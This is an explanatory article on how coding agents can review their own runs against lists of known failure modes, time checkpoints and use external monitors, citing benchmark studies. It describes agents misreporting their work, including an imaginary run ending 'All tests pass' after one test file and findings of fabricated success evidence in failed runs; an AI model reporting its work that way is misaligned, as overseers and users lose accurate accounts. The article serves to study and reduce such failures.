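# Self-checks during a coding agent's run: reviewing for known failure modes, limiting repairs and reporting what remains

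## How a coding agent works and what a mid-run check adds

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to change software. Someone gives it a task, such as fixing a reported bug, and the model searches the code, edits files and runs commands until it returns a finished change. Often nobody watches these steps, so an early mistake can reach that change unnoticed. A mid-run self-check is one way to find such mistakes sooner. The agent pauses during the task, compares its recent actions with a list of known failure modes (recurring ways a run goes wrong) and repairs what it finds before continuing.

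Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, tested such checks with AdaMAST, a system that builds a list of named failures from records of an agent's past runs. The agent reviews its work against that list at set points in a task, has at most three attempts to repair what it finds, and must then report whatever is still wrong.

### The agent loop

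A language model by itself can only produce text. To work on a codebase, it needs a harness, which is software that gives it tools, runs the tools it calls and determines when the run ends. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its coding agent Claude Code as a harness in this sense. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) introduced another harness, also called SWE-agent, and compared it with a plain Linux shell. On 300 tasks, GPT-4 Turbo solved 11% with the shell and 18% with SWE-agent's purpose-built commands for searching, viewing and editing files.

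Model and harness work in a loop, which Anthropic's documentation sets out in five steps:

1. The harness sends the model the task, together with standing instructions and a description of each tool.
2. The model replies with text, with one or more tool calls, or with both.
3. The harness runs the tool calls and adds their output to the conversation.
4. The model reads the longer conversation and replies again, and so on for as many turns as it needs.
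5. When a reply contains no tool call, the harness ends the run and returns that reply as the result.

On a bug-fixing task, the result that counts is a patch, a file that lists the lines of code to change.

A run normally ends when the model decides to stop. According to Anthropic's user guide *Loop engineering*, the loop stops when "Claude judges it has completed the task" or needs more context. None of the five steps tests that judgement. Cemri and colleagues note that Claude Code verifies its edits unprompted, whereas SWE-agent reflects on its work only when instructed to. But even in Claude Code, the model chooses which tests to run and interprets the output.

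Limits on turns or spending can also end a run. Claude Code users can cap the number of turns, and a run that hits the cap stops without a final message. Yang and colleagues limited SWE-agent to $4 per task, after which it automatically submitted whatever edits existed. If the only self-check is an instruction to review the work before submitting, an agent stopped by a limit never does that review.

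### An imaginary bug fix

Suppose a small Python library has a function, `parse_duration`, that turns text such as "1h30m" into seconds. A user reports that `parse_duration("1h 30m")`, with a space, raises an error. An agent takes the task:

1. It searches for `parse_duration`. The harness returns two places: the function itself in `duration.py`, and a call to it in `cli.py`, the library's command-line tool.
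2. It opens `cli.py` and decides to remove the space there, before the text reaches the function.
3. It edits `cli.py`. The new line removes spaces from everything the user types, including file names.
4. It writes a scratch script, `try_it.py`, which runs the command-line tool with "1h 30m". The output is 5400, the right number of seconds.
5. It runs `tests/test_cli.py`, and all 12 tests pass.
6. It submits the patch with the message "Fixed the parsing error. All tests pass."

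The bug is still there, so a program that calls `parse_duration` directly gets the same error as before. The command-line tool can also no longer open a file with a space in its name. A test in `tests/test_files.py` would have shown this, but the agent never ran it. The patch also contains the scratch script.

The trace is the record of these steps, including every message, tool call, tool output and edit. Claude Code saves it to a file as the run proceeds. The model's context does not always include the whole trace. SWE-agent shortens every tool output except the last five to a single line, and Claude Code replaces older messages with a summary when the conversation grows too long. In a longer run, the search result that pointed to `duration.py` might no longer be in the context by the time the agent submits.

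A hook is a point in the run where the harness automatically executes code or a prompt supplied by the user. Claude Code has hooks before a tool runs, after it returns and when the agent finishes, among others. A hook after step 3 could start a checkpoint, a pause in which the agent must review its recent trace. Anthropic also uses "checkpoint" for the file snapshots that Claude Code saves so that a user can undo an edit, but those involve no review.

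A submit gate is a test in the harness, run at step 6, that blocks a submission until certain conditions hold. Cemri and colleagues added one to SWE-agent, which has no hooks. The agent's instructions set out three checkpoints, and the gate rejected any submission that was missing a checkpoint's marker.

### Where errors enter and which check can catch them

The imaginary run contains four errors that occur at different steps. The table compares a checkpoint right after the first edit, a check just before submission, and a report the agent must write at the end.

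| Error | Checkpoint after step 3 | Check before submission | Required report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix in `cli.py` instead of `duration.py` | Can catch it, with one edit to redo | Can catch it, but the agent must also redo its testing | Discloses it only if a check found it |
| Spaces removed from file names | Can catch it from the edit itself | Can catch it by running all the tests | Names the failing test if repair fails |
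| Scratch script in the patch | Too early: the file does not exist yet | Can catch it from the list of changed files | Shows it if the report must list changed files |
| "All tests pass" after one test file | Too early | Can catch the missing test runs | Shows it if the report must state which tests ran |

The choice of `cli.py` is the costliest of the four, because every later step builds on it. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, write the memory of an agent at step t as

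M_t = μ(M_{t−1}, O_t, Z_{t−1}, E_{t−1})

where μ is the update rule, O_t the new observation, Z_{t−1} the previous reasoning and E_{t−1} the feedback from the last action. The reasoning of step 2 is therefore part of what the model works from at step 3 and afterwards. Feedback could have corrected it. But the scratch script and the 12 tests all go through the command-line tool, where the fix works, so the feedback made a wrong decision look right.

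SWE-agent already has a simpler guard against bad edits. It runs a linter, which scans code for mistakes without executing it, on each edit. The harness discards invalid edits and prompts the model to try again. This check doesn't depend on the model's judgement, but it wouldn't flag the edit to `cli.py`, which is valid Python.

The false claim about the tests is different because it appears in the final message, which the model writes after the last check. Cemri and colleagues include this failure in their list, describing a partial test run that the agent reports as success. A report that must include the exact test command and its output makes such a claim harder to make. The report doesn't repair anything, but it is most useful when the agent has run all the tests, seen the failure in `test_files.py` and used up its repair attempts. Without the report, the user might hear only that the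 bug is fixed.

Some errors can get past all of these checks. If the model has misinterpreted the bug report, it may well repeat the error in every review.

### How hidden tests score a patch

To test whether self-checks help, researchers need a way to judge the patch that does not rely on the agent's own account. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) provides one, using 2,294 GitHub issues, mostly bug reports and feature requests, from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the text of an issue and the code as it stood before the human fix. After the agent submits a patch, the evaluation software applies it and runs two sets of tests. The first set, with at least one test per task, fails on the old code and passes after a correct fix. The second set, with a median of 51 tests per task, passes both before and after a correct fix, so a failure there shows that the patch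 damaged other features. The model does not see the scoring tests (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026), but it can write its own tests or run those already in the repository.

A task counts as resolved only if every test passes, and the resolution rate is the share of tasks resolved. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) points out that this rule counts a partial fix, a fix that breaks something else and a run with no valid patch as the same failure. A check can therefore improve a patch without raising the resolution rate. For example, the patch to `cli.py` would fail both a test that calls `parse_duration` directly and a test of file names, so a checkpoint that led the agent to repair only one of the two problems would leave the score unchanged. Deleting the scratch script would also leave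 it unchanged, because no test checks for that file.

Expert reviewers working with OpenAI chose the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified to avoid unfair tests and vague descriptions, but some problems remain. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that 5% to 10% of the tasks are flawed. OpenAI later audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious problems in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set, before counting any flawed tasks among the other 362. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from training, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. These faults matter less for comparing the same model on the same tasks with and without self-checks than for ranking different models. But tests that reject correct fixes still limit how many more tasks a model can pass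 with self-checks.

Cemri and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified Mini, which has 50 of the 500 tasks. It is cheaper to run, but a single task moves the resolution rate by two percentage points. Sources differ on how the tasks were chosen. The leaderboard page *SWE-bench Verified Mini* calls them a random subset, while *SWE-bench_Verified_Mini_Agentic*, part of the documentation for the evaluation tool EvalScope, says the subset keeps the full set's distribution of difficulty and test pass rates. All 50 tasks come from two projects, the web framework Django and the documentation tool Sphinx. A random draw across 12 projects would be very unlikely to produce that result. Results on these tasks may not carry over to other kinds of software.

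### Reflection between attempts and within one

Two papers from March 2023 are the usual starting point for having a language model criticise its own work. In one of them, *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), the same model writes a draft, comments on it in free text and rewrites it, for up to four rounds. Each round takes one piece of text and returns another, so there is no long run to interrupt. The method raised the share of programs that GPT-4 managed to optimise from 27.3% to 36.0%. Specific comments also worked better than generic ones. On the same task, ChatGPT scored 27.5% with specific comments, 26.0% with generic ones and 24.8% with none.

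The method barely helped on mathematics problems, where GPT-4's score rose from 92.9% to 93.1%. The models could not detect wrong answers, and ChatGPT commented that everything looked good on 94% of the problems. The gain rose to more than five percentage points when an outside source could identify wrong answers. An agent that reviews its own trace has the same weakness unless it gets outside evidence of its errors, such as a test run.

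*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) applied self-criticism to agents that act over many steps. After an evaluator scores a complete attempt, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong, which goes into a memory that usually holds one to three reflections. The agent then restarts the task with these reflections in its context. On 134 simulated household tasks, a simple rule could also interrupt an attempt if the agent had repeated an action and received the same response for more than three cycles, or had taken more than 30 actions. The agent then reflected, reset the environment and began a new trial rather than continuing the current one. With this rule, it completed 130 of the tasks over a series of trials.

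At a checkpoint, the agent keeps its work so far, repairs the faulty part and carries on within the same attempt. This avoids starting over and suits tasks that allow only one submission. But the agent makes the repair with a conversation history that may still contain the reasoning behind the error, whereas a Reflexion agent begins again with only its notes.

Later experiments often use the name "Reflexion" more loosely than for the 2023 method. In the AdaMAST study, the "Reflexion" condition is free-text reflection at checkpoints within a single run. In *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026), an evaluator scores the "Reflexion" agent after each action, and Arunkumar and colleagues describe Reflexion as agents refining their plans before they act. A result under that name is not always evidence about the 2023 method, so it helps to check when the reflection took place.

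Setting up a self-check starts with a list of failure modes, because the agent needs something to compare its actions with. The next step is to decide when the agent should stop and how to attach the checks to the harness. The setup then covers how to review the trace, limit repair attempts and report what the agent could not fix. Measuring whether the checks helped, and judging how far the evidence supports using them, is possible only after these steps.

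## Building the list of failure modes

At a checkpoint, an agent looks for the failures on its list, so it will probably miss any that the list leaves out. A team can adopt a published list, have a model derive one from the agent's own traces, or write one by hand after reading failed runs. Each entry is a failure code with a name, a definition and the evidence that shows the failure.

### Three sources for a list

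*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) presents MAST, a list of 14 failure modes. To build it, six experts read 150 traces from five systems in which several agents divide a task. They noted failures without using fixed categories, and continued until further traces showed no new kinds. Five modes concern system design, such as repeating finished steps or not recognising that the task is complete. Six concern cooperation between agents, such as withholding information. The other three are stopping too early, checking too little and checking wrongly. When a model applied the list to 1,642 traces, step repetition was the most common mode, at 15.7% of the failures it found.

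A team can use MAST before its agent has produced any traces, and experts have already tested how consistently they apply its definitions. But the failure mode of withholding information from other agents does not apply to an agent that works alone, and a code such as "no or incomplete verification" does not specify which tests to run. Cemri and colleagues do not claim that MAST is exhaustive, and they found that failures differed markedly between systems.

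*An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides a list specific to coding. It examines 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that at least one of three tools had failed, and sorts the failures into 25 types under three phases: locating the fault, repairing it, and testing and revising the repair. All three tools used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so some of these failures may be rarer now. Even with the same model, the tool that followed a fixed sequence of stages tended to look for the fault in the wrong place, whereas the agents more often got stuck in repetitive loops during the repair.

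In *Pairing Matters*, Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026) ran three models under six harnesses on the same 100 tasks and classified all 1,100 failed runs. Success rates depended on the combination of model and harness. Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 63 tasks with OpenHands and 22 with SWE-agent, while GLM-4.7-Flash solved 42 with OpenHands and 51 with SWE-agent. A model's most common failures under one harness were also not always its most common under another. This is the main reason to build the list from one's own traces and to revise it after changing the model or the harness.

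AdaMAST, by some of the researchers behind MAST, automates that work. It needs a pool of traces, but nobody has to label them or write the codes.

The manual route is slower. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends reading about 100 traces from start to finish, including apparent successes in which the agent skipped verification. For each trace, the reader records the first upstream failure, the earliest error that materially changed the run's chances of success. An error qualifies if the later failure could not have happened in the same way had that step been correct. In the imaginary bug fix, the first upstream failure is the decision to edit `cli.py`. The reader then groups the notes into five to ten classes.

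Someone who knows the codebase can notice failures that an automated evaluator would miss, and can see where the trace lacks the information needed to explain them. But the evidence for the method is thin. Jarmak bases it on one observational study and one practitioner's guide, and says nobody has measured whether 100 is the right number of traces.

### How AdaMAST drafts its codes

AdaMAST turns a pool of traces into a draft list in eight steps:

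1. A model reads a sample of traces and describes the domain, its terminology and its common errors.
2. A script extracts the names of the agents, and a model works out what role each one plays. A separate script flags patterns such as loops, refusals, tool errors and output that breaks off.
3. The model drafts system-level codes (axis A), for failures whose remedy lies in the harness.
4. It drafts role-specific codes (axis B), for failures whose remedy lies in one agent's role.
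5. It drafts domain-specific codes (axis C), for failures that call for more knowledge of the task.
6. It removes duplicates across the three axes.
7. It checks that each code has a suitable name and sits on the right axis.
8. It looks for remaining overlaps and gaps, and repairs them.

Claude Code worked as a single agent in these experiments, so its B codes refer to the planning, editing and verifying phases of its work. A standard run takes at least 17 model calls before any repairs. In 203 recorded runs of the pipeline, the median number of codes fell from 24 in the draft list to 20.

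Only the B codes come purely from the traces. For axes A and C, the model first lists likely failures in such a system, then keeps those that the traces support. There is no strong evidence for dividing the codes into three axes. Cemri and colleagues compared the full list with a flat one on two question-answering benchmarks. The full list did better by 3.3 and 1.7 percentage points, but these differences were statistically inconclusive. The axes still help a developer see where to look for a remedy.

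### The agreement gate

Before the list goes into use, four language models apply it to traces held out for the purpose. They work on five traces per round:

1. Each model looks for errors independently.
2. The group keeps an error if at least two of the four found it.
3. The models assign each error to an axis.
4. They assign it a code.
5. They discuss disagreements about codes, for at most two rounds.

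The list passes if agreement between models (Cohen's kappa, averaged over all pairs) is at least 0.75 and coverage is at least 0.70. Coverage presumably means the share of errors that fit at least one code. If the list falls short, the pipeline merges, adds or relabels codes and tries again, for up to five rounds.

Kappa corrects for the agreement that two annotators would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

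Here p_o is the share of cases on which they agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each gave the same proportion of yes and no answers at random.

Suppose two annotators judge whether a code applies to each of 100 traces. To use Jarmak's numbers, both say no for 85 traces and yes for 5, and they disagree on the other 10, with each saying yes to five. They agree on 90% of the traces, but each says no 90% of the time, so they would agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. To reach 0.75 with the same proportions of yes and no, they would have to agree on about 96 traces.

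If both annotators marked a failure mode as absent from every trace, they would agree completely, but kappa would be undefined because its denominator, 1 − p_e, would be zero. The traces therefore need to include some cases of a rare failure, and a round of five may contain none.

AdaMAST calculates kappa for broad failure areas, so two models can choose different codes in the same area and still count as agreeing. The models also build up a shared set of decision rules and examples from round to round, which helps them agree whether or not the rules are right.

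The gate tests whether annotators use the list consistently, and Cemri and colleagues state that it does not show the codes are correct. For example, four models could almost perfectly apply a code for any patch that changes more than one file, but many good fixes need changes in two files. An agent that treated the code as a failure would waste its repair attempts and might damage a working patch.

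### Comparison with expert labels

Cemri and colleagues tested correctness on 117 agent traces from the TRAIL collection, in which four expert software engineers had labelled the errors using a hand-written list of 20 categories. AdaMAST produced a list of 29 codes without seeing those labels. A panel of four models then labelled the traces twice, once with each list, using the same prompts. The panel's agreement with the engineers reached a kappa of 0.682 with AdaMAST's codes, compared with 0.516 with the hand-written categories.

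The result favours the derived list, but it depends on a lenient rule that counted a failure area as present if any one of the four models reported it. Requiring two models lowered kappa for AdaMAST's list to 0.500, and requiring three lowered it to 0.307. A procedure that made the models cite evidence and discuss their answers reached a kappa of 0.725 with the two-model rule.

These figures cover only three broad areas: reasoning, planning and system errors. On the 20 detailed categories, the panel's agreement with the experts was about 0.34. The panel could usually recognise the general kind of failure but was much less reliable about the specific one. The traces also came from general research questions, so they don't directly test a list for software repair.

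### Codes for Claude Code and how to rank them

The list for Claude Code has 32 codes: 4 for the system, 12 for phases of work and 16 for the domain. AdaMAST derived them from runs without self-checks. GPT-5 then looked for the codes in 150 runs, which covered 50 tasks under three conditions: no checks, checks using MAST and checks using AdaMAST.

| Code | Definition | Runs in which it fired |
|---|---|---|
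| A.2 Execution environment mismatch | The tools, packages or versions differ from what the agent assumed | 7 |
| B.2 Edit patch lacks test updates | The patch changes behaviour without adding or updating tests | 26 |
| B.3 Edit overbroad patch footprint | The patch changes unrelated files or restructures code unnecessarily | 12 |
| B.7 Verify partial run misreported as success | The agent runs some of the tests and reports that everything passes | 61 |
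| B.8 Verify ignored import or syntax errors | The agent leaves out or plays down such errors when it reports the result | 6 |
| C.4 Wrong component or layer targeted | The fix is in the wrong part of the system | 3 |

The imaginary bug fix would trigger at least three of these. The edit to `cli.py` is C.4, the message "All tests pass" is B.7, and the scratch script is arguably B.3.

Only 16 of the 32 codes fired, and B.7 and B.2 account for 87 of the 135 firings. However, frequency alone is a poor guide to importance. For example, B.2 cannot lower a SWE-bench score directly, because the benchmark supplies its own tests.

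A better ranking would also reflect how often runs fail when the code fires. Overall, 51 of the 150 runs (34%) failed to solve the task. B.3 fired in 12 runs, and 11 of them (92%) failed. B.7 fired in 61 runs, and 25 of them (41%) failed, compared with 26 of the 89 runs (29%) in which it didn't fire. With samples of this size, the gap between 41% and 29% could easily be chance. The gap for B.3 is much too large to be chance, although its 12 runs may include the same task more than once. Seven of the 12 were runs without checks, so the 12 cover at least seven different tasks.

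B.3 is therefore the stronger warning sign, but it may not cause the failures. An agent that does not understand a bug may change code in many places, and removing the extra changes would not give it the right fix. B.7 also deserves attention, even though most runs in which it fired succeeded, because a user who reads that all tests pass may skip a check that would have found a fault.

On another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, the number of fired codes was a modest signal of whether an attempt succeeded. Cemri and colleagues took 17 tasks that an agent had tried five times with mixed results. Successful attempts had a median of three fired codes and failed ones had four. Choosing the attempt with the fewest fired codes for each task would give a success rate of 67%, compared with 58% for a random choice. It therefore makes more sense to judge a run by which codes fired than by how many.

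### How many traces to use, and from where

Cemri and colleagues tested how the number of traces affects the result, but only in mathematics. They derived lists from 5, 10, 20 and 40 traces of an agent working on TheoremQA, a set of university-level problems. They then used each list to guide an automated search for a better version of the agent.

| Traces | Codes in the list | Accuracy after the search |
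|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 60.0% |
| 10 | 17 | 60.0% |
| 20 | 16 | 50.0% |
| 40 | 21 | 56.7% |
| No list | – | about 46.7% |

The search did better with every list than without one, but using more traces did not steadily improve the result. The test used 30 problems, so the difference between 60% and 50% is three problems. It shows that five traces can yield a useful list for that kind of search, but five may not be enough for checks during a coding task.

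A short calculation suggests they often won't be. B.3 fired in 8% of the Claude Code runs. If each trace has an independent 8% chance of containing this failure, the chance of seeing at least one example is 34% with five traces, 81% with 20 and 96% with 40. A list made from five traces would miss the strongest warning sign about two times in three, unless the model added it from general knowledge.

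Lists of failure modes from different domains share few specific codes. Cemri and colleagues compared six lists using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of codes two lists share by the number of distinct codes across both. The mean was 0.14, equivalent to two lists of 20 codes sharing about five. When they grouped the codes into general families, such as looping or running out of context, the mean rose to 0.50.

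A borrowed list may still work well despite low overlap, since separate runs of the pipeline may give the same failure different names. In a search on science questions, the matching list led to 37.8% accuracy, against 35.6% and 33.3% with lists from other domains. Each gap amounts to fewer than two of the 40 questions in the set. For choosing the best of several finished runs, a list from olympiad problems did as well as the matching one or slightly better.

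The format of the list may not matter much either. In another TheoremQA search, accuracy was 56.7% with either named codes or raw excerpts from the traces, and 61.1% with a prose summary. Results varied enough between repeated runs to explain the gap. Plain notes from a manual review may therefore work as well as a formal list, although nobody has tested this at checkpoints.

A team can start with a published list and replace it as traces accumulate. If the team plans to measure the effect of its checks, it should derive the list from tasks it won't use in the measurement. The SWE-agent list came from runs on Verified Mini, and Cemri and colleagues then tested it on the same benchmark, so some codes may fit those tasks unusually well.

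### Whether a model should say what caused a failure

Jarmak argues against letting a model make the final decision about causes. In a study by Zhang and colleagues that Jarmak cites, experts marked the agent and the step responsible for failures in 127 multi-agent systems. The best automated method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. A later method identified the right step in 36.2%. Jarmak would let models rank cases, group similar ones and propose causes, but wants a named person to approve any conclusion that changes a repair or the interpretation of a test.

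This objection applies only partly to AdaMAST, because its annotators label the kinds of failure that appear in a trace and do not need to identify the step that decided the outcome. But a list is most useful when its codes describe causes. If a model mistakes a symptom for a cause, the agent will keep repairing the symptom.

The form of the trace also affects how well a model can find the responsible step. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents*, tested this on 80 failed runs that three people had labelled. Their system found the right step in 55% of cases with the raw trace, and in 85% with a structured version that linked each step to the information it used, the reason it ran and the part of the harness behind it. These figures are hard to compare with the 14.2% because the data and methods differ, but they suggest that poor records are part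 of the reason for poor attribution.

A sensible compromise is to have a model draft the list and a person check it against about 20 recent failed runs, the number Jarmak suggests starting with in a manual review. The person should first check the codes that will trigger repairs, and ask whether correcting each failure would have changed the result.

### Repairing the harness instead

Some failures recur because of the harness, and reminding the agent will not remove them. Chen and colleagues built HarnessFix, which uses traces of failed runs to repair the harness. It finds the steps responsible for each failure, links them to the relevant code or prompts, and groups similar cases. For each group, it selects a type of repair, writes a patch and tests it on separate tasks. It accepts the patch only if the target problem improves without too many new failures elsewhere.

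One example comes from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps. An agent sent a payment request without the required email address. The harness caught the error but recorded the step as a success and let the agent finish, even though no payment request existed. An agent reviewing its trace would have seen a successful step, so even a good list of failure modes might not have helped. The repair made the error visible and required evidence of the new payment request before the agent could finish.

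With GPT-5 mini, HarnessFix raised success rates on four benchmarks by between 6.3 and 18.4 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, the rate rose from 45.3% to 57.3%. A version that could change only the prompts achieved a quarter of that gain, reaching 48.3%, which indicates that instructions alone leave many correctable failures in place. The starting harness there was mini-swe-agent, which is deliberately minimal, so a more developed harness may gain less. The prompt-only version did not use checkpoints, so the experiment does not compare harness repair with self-checks.

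Harness repairs based on one model's failures can also help other models. Chen and colleagues repaired a harness using GPT-5 mini's failures on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, then ran it with four other models. All four improved, by 5.5 to 9.5 points.

### Sorting the codes

Not every code needs to go to the agent for review. AdaMAST already separates its codes in this way when it chooses between finished runs: simple scripts detect failures with a clear signature, such as repeated retries, and a model judges the rest. A team can sort the codes for its mid-run checks with two questions:

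1. Could the agent have avoided the failure with the information and tools it had? If not, repair the harness.
2. If so, can a program detect the failure from the files, commands or test output? If it can, use an external check, meaning one whose result does not depend on the model's opinion. If it cannot, leave the code for the agent's review.

| Failure | Where it belongs | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
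| A.2 Environment mismatch | Harness | Install the missing packages and tell the agent which versions it has |
| Errors recorded as successes | Harness | Show the agent the original error |
| B.7 Partial test run reported as success | External check | Compare the test commands in the trace with the required ones |
| B.8 Ignored import or syntax errors | External check | Import the changed modules and block submission if this fails |
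| B.3 Overbroad patch | External check, then review | List the changed files and have the agent justify each one |
| C.4 Wrong component or layer | Agent's review | Compare the location of the fix with the code that produces the error |

B.3 needs both kinds of check because a program can list the changed files but cannot tell which changes the task requires.

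## Deciding when the agent should check

A list of failure modes is most useful while a mistake is still easy to undo, so the best time to check depends on when runs tend to go wrong and how much a check disturbs runs that are going well.

### When failed runs go wrong

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied when failures occur in command-line agents in *Failure as a Process*. They collected 3,843 runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, using seven models under three harnesses. To compare the combinations fairly, they kept 89 tasks that every combination had attempted, which left 1,794 runs to annotate. Of these, 1,184 had failed. A model drafted the annotations, and two people reviewed each failed run and decided the labels.

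The annotators marked three points in each failed run, counting one piece of reasoning plus one action as a step:

- **Decisive error:** the mistake that led to the failure, which is not always the first mistake. The median was step 7.
- **Lock-in:** the point after which the agent never got back on course. Half the runs had reached it by about step 12.
- **First visible signal:** the first output showing that something was wrong. The median was about step 16.

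The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so the decisive error typically came in the first third and became visible about ten steps later. In one run, the agent had to build a website inside an existing repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6, the agent had settled on the wrong directory. It wrote every page there and saw no error until step 23, when Git reported that the directory was not a repository.

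The recovery window is the number of steps between the decisive error and lock-in. The median window was one step, much shorter than the gap between the two medians above, because window lengths varied so much. About 39% of decisive errors left no window, while 44% left at least three steps and 20% left more than ten.

False premises, where the agent acts on an assumption it has not verified, caused 30.7% of the decisive errors. For example, one agent tried to use `sudo`, a program for running commands as an administrator. The output showed that `sudo` was not installed, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission to create a directory. Another 14.9% of the errors came from neglecting a stated requirement. An early check could catch both kinds by comparing the agent's assumptions with the task and the environment. It would help less with the 24.0% that came from missing knowledge, because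 a review doesn't supply what the model doesn't know.

Error messages appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%), but agents in successful runs responded to at least one in 92% of cases, compared with 37% in failed runs before lock-in. Waiting for an error message is therefore not enough. A checkpoint that makes the agent explain each recent error message might help even when it reveals nothing new.

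The exact step numbers may not apply elsewhere. The models included Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, both from 2025, and the study left out runs that timed out or ended abnormally.

### What a check at the end can still do

If a run goes wrong at step 7 and ends at step 27, a check made only before submission comes 20 steps late, and repairing the error may mean redoing most of the work. The check may also miss the error if it covers only recent steps. In the website run, a command failed at step 2, but the agent then wrote page after page without an error, and nothing in those later steps would have led a reviewer back to the failed command.

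The agent's own account is also less reliable by then. Zhao, Li and colleagues found fabricated evidence of success in 26% of failed runs, and 84% of the fabrication began at or after lock-in.

However, a late repair may still be possible after lock-in. The term means only that the annotators saw no recovery in runs where nothing forced the agent to review its work. The agent in the website run could probably have moved its pages into the repository at step 23. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) describes SWE-agent runs in which work after the first passing self-test fixed 24 failing patches and broke three passing ones.

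*Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a useful check at submission. An agent had to fix a bug in how Django deletes a database object. Django has a standard deletion path and a faster one for objects that nothing else depends on. The bug was in the faster path, but the agent changed the standard one. When the agent tried to submit, a second model detected the mistake and blocked the submission. The agent then fixed the faster path and solved the task.

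A final check is therefore worth keeping if the agent uses it to reread the original request and reconsider where to make the fix. It is also the agent's only chance to examine the finished patch.

### AdaMAST's checkpoints

AdaMAST adds checks before that point. Cemri and colleagues describe three kinds of checkpoint:

- Observable checkpoints follow an event in the environment, such as a tool returning its output.
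- Introspective checkpoints follow a change in the agent's own state, such as a decision to stop exploring and start editing.
- A mandatory checkpoint comes before submission.

The schedule depends on the harness:

| Harness | First checkpoint | Second checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | After the initial exploration of the repository | After the first round of edits | Before submission |
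| Claude Code | After tool calls | When a sub-agent finishes | At task completion |

A sub-agent is a separate agent that the main one starts for part of the task. Hooks let Claude Code detect all its events automatically, whereas in SWE-agent the model has to recognise when it has finished exploring.

SWE-agent's first checkpoint is well timed to catch errors that start with a false premise, because the agent has settled on an explanation but has not yet acted on it. In the imaginary bug fix, this checkpoint would come between steps 2 and 3, when the search result listing both files is still recent. The second checkpoint can catch problems that appear only in the edit. But there is no checkpoint between the first edits and submission, so an error in the middle of a long run could go unnoticed until the end.

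Claude Code's schedule covers the middle of a run much better, and the checks added little cost or time. In one round of 50 tasks, the average cost per task was $0.53 without checks and $0.54 with AdaMAST, and the median duration rose from 434 to 470 seconds. The average cost with the older MAST list was $0.49, so cost differences of this size may be due to chance. These totals suggest that the agent did not write a full review after every tool call.

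The experiments do not show which schedule is better. The two harnesses used different models. Cemri and colleagues varied the content of the checks, but all the SWE-agent versions with reflection paused at the same three points.

### Checks at fixed intervals

A simpler schedule is to check every few steps. The recovery windows give a rough estimate of how often a check would come before lock-in, assuming the decisive error is equally likely to fall anywhere between two checks. Checking after every step would be in time in 61% of the failed runs, checking every three steps in about half, and checking every five steps in between 38% and 49%. Checking every five steps instead of every step therefore removes four-fifths of the checks, but loses only about a fifth to two-fifths of the runs in which a check would have come in time.

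A check can come in time and still miss the error, and more frequent checks will not help much if the reviewer cannot recognise it. Zhao, Li and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening parts of 600 runs and asked whether each run had already passed lock-in. 82% of its alarms were correct, but it caught only 18.2% of the locked-in cases when given just the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the main requirements. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures before lock-in.

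Wang and colleagues tested the interval between checks directly, but they used a separate monitor instead of having the agent review its own work. Every few steps, GPT-5.2 read the recent trace and advised an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model. They ran the agent on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, with two harnesses, mini-swe-agent and Moatless, which has structured tools for searching and editing.

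| Interval | Resolution rate, mini-swe-agent | Tokens per task | Resolution rate, Moatless | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 17.0% | 1.42 million | 24.0% | 0.32 million |
| 7 steps | 26.3% | 1.33 million | 31.0% | 0.42 million |
| 5 steps | 34.0% | 1.75 million | 30.7% | 0.39 million |
| 3 steps | 33.3% | 2.38 million | 33.0% | 0.48 million |

With mini-swe-agent, checking every five steps did better than every seven, but checking every three steps didn't improve results further and used 36% more tokens. With Moatless, the interval made little difference. Some of the improvement over no monitor presumably came from the stronger model's advice, which an agent reviewing its own work would not have.

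No study appears to have varied how often a coding agent reviews its own work while keeping everything else the same. The results for separate monitors are the closest evidence available.

The interval between checks can also adapt to the run. Cadence, Wang and colleagues' system, first inspects the run after five steps. If the monitor finds no serious problem, the next interval grows by two steps, up to a maximum of 20. If it finds one, it discards the agent's proposed step, asks for another and returns to an interval of five. With this schedule, mini-swe-agent solved 42.3% of the tasks with an average of 5.9 inspections. With the same monitor at a fixed interval of three steps, it solved 45.7% with 12.5 inspections, though the difference in tasks solved could be chance. At a fixed interval of five steps, it solved 42.0% with 8.0 inspections. The adaptive schedule's main benefit over these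 two was fewer checks.

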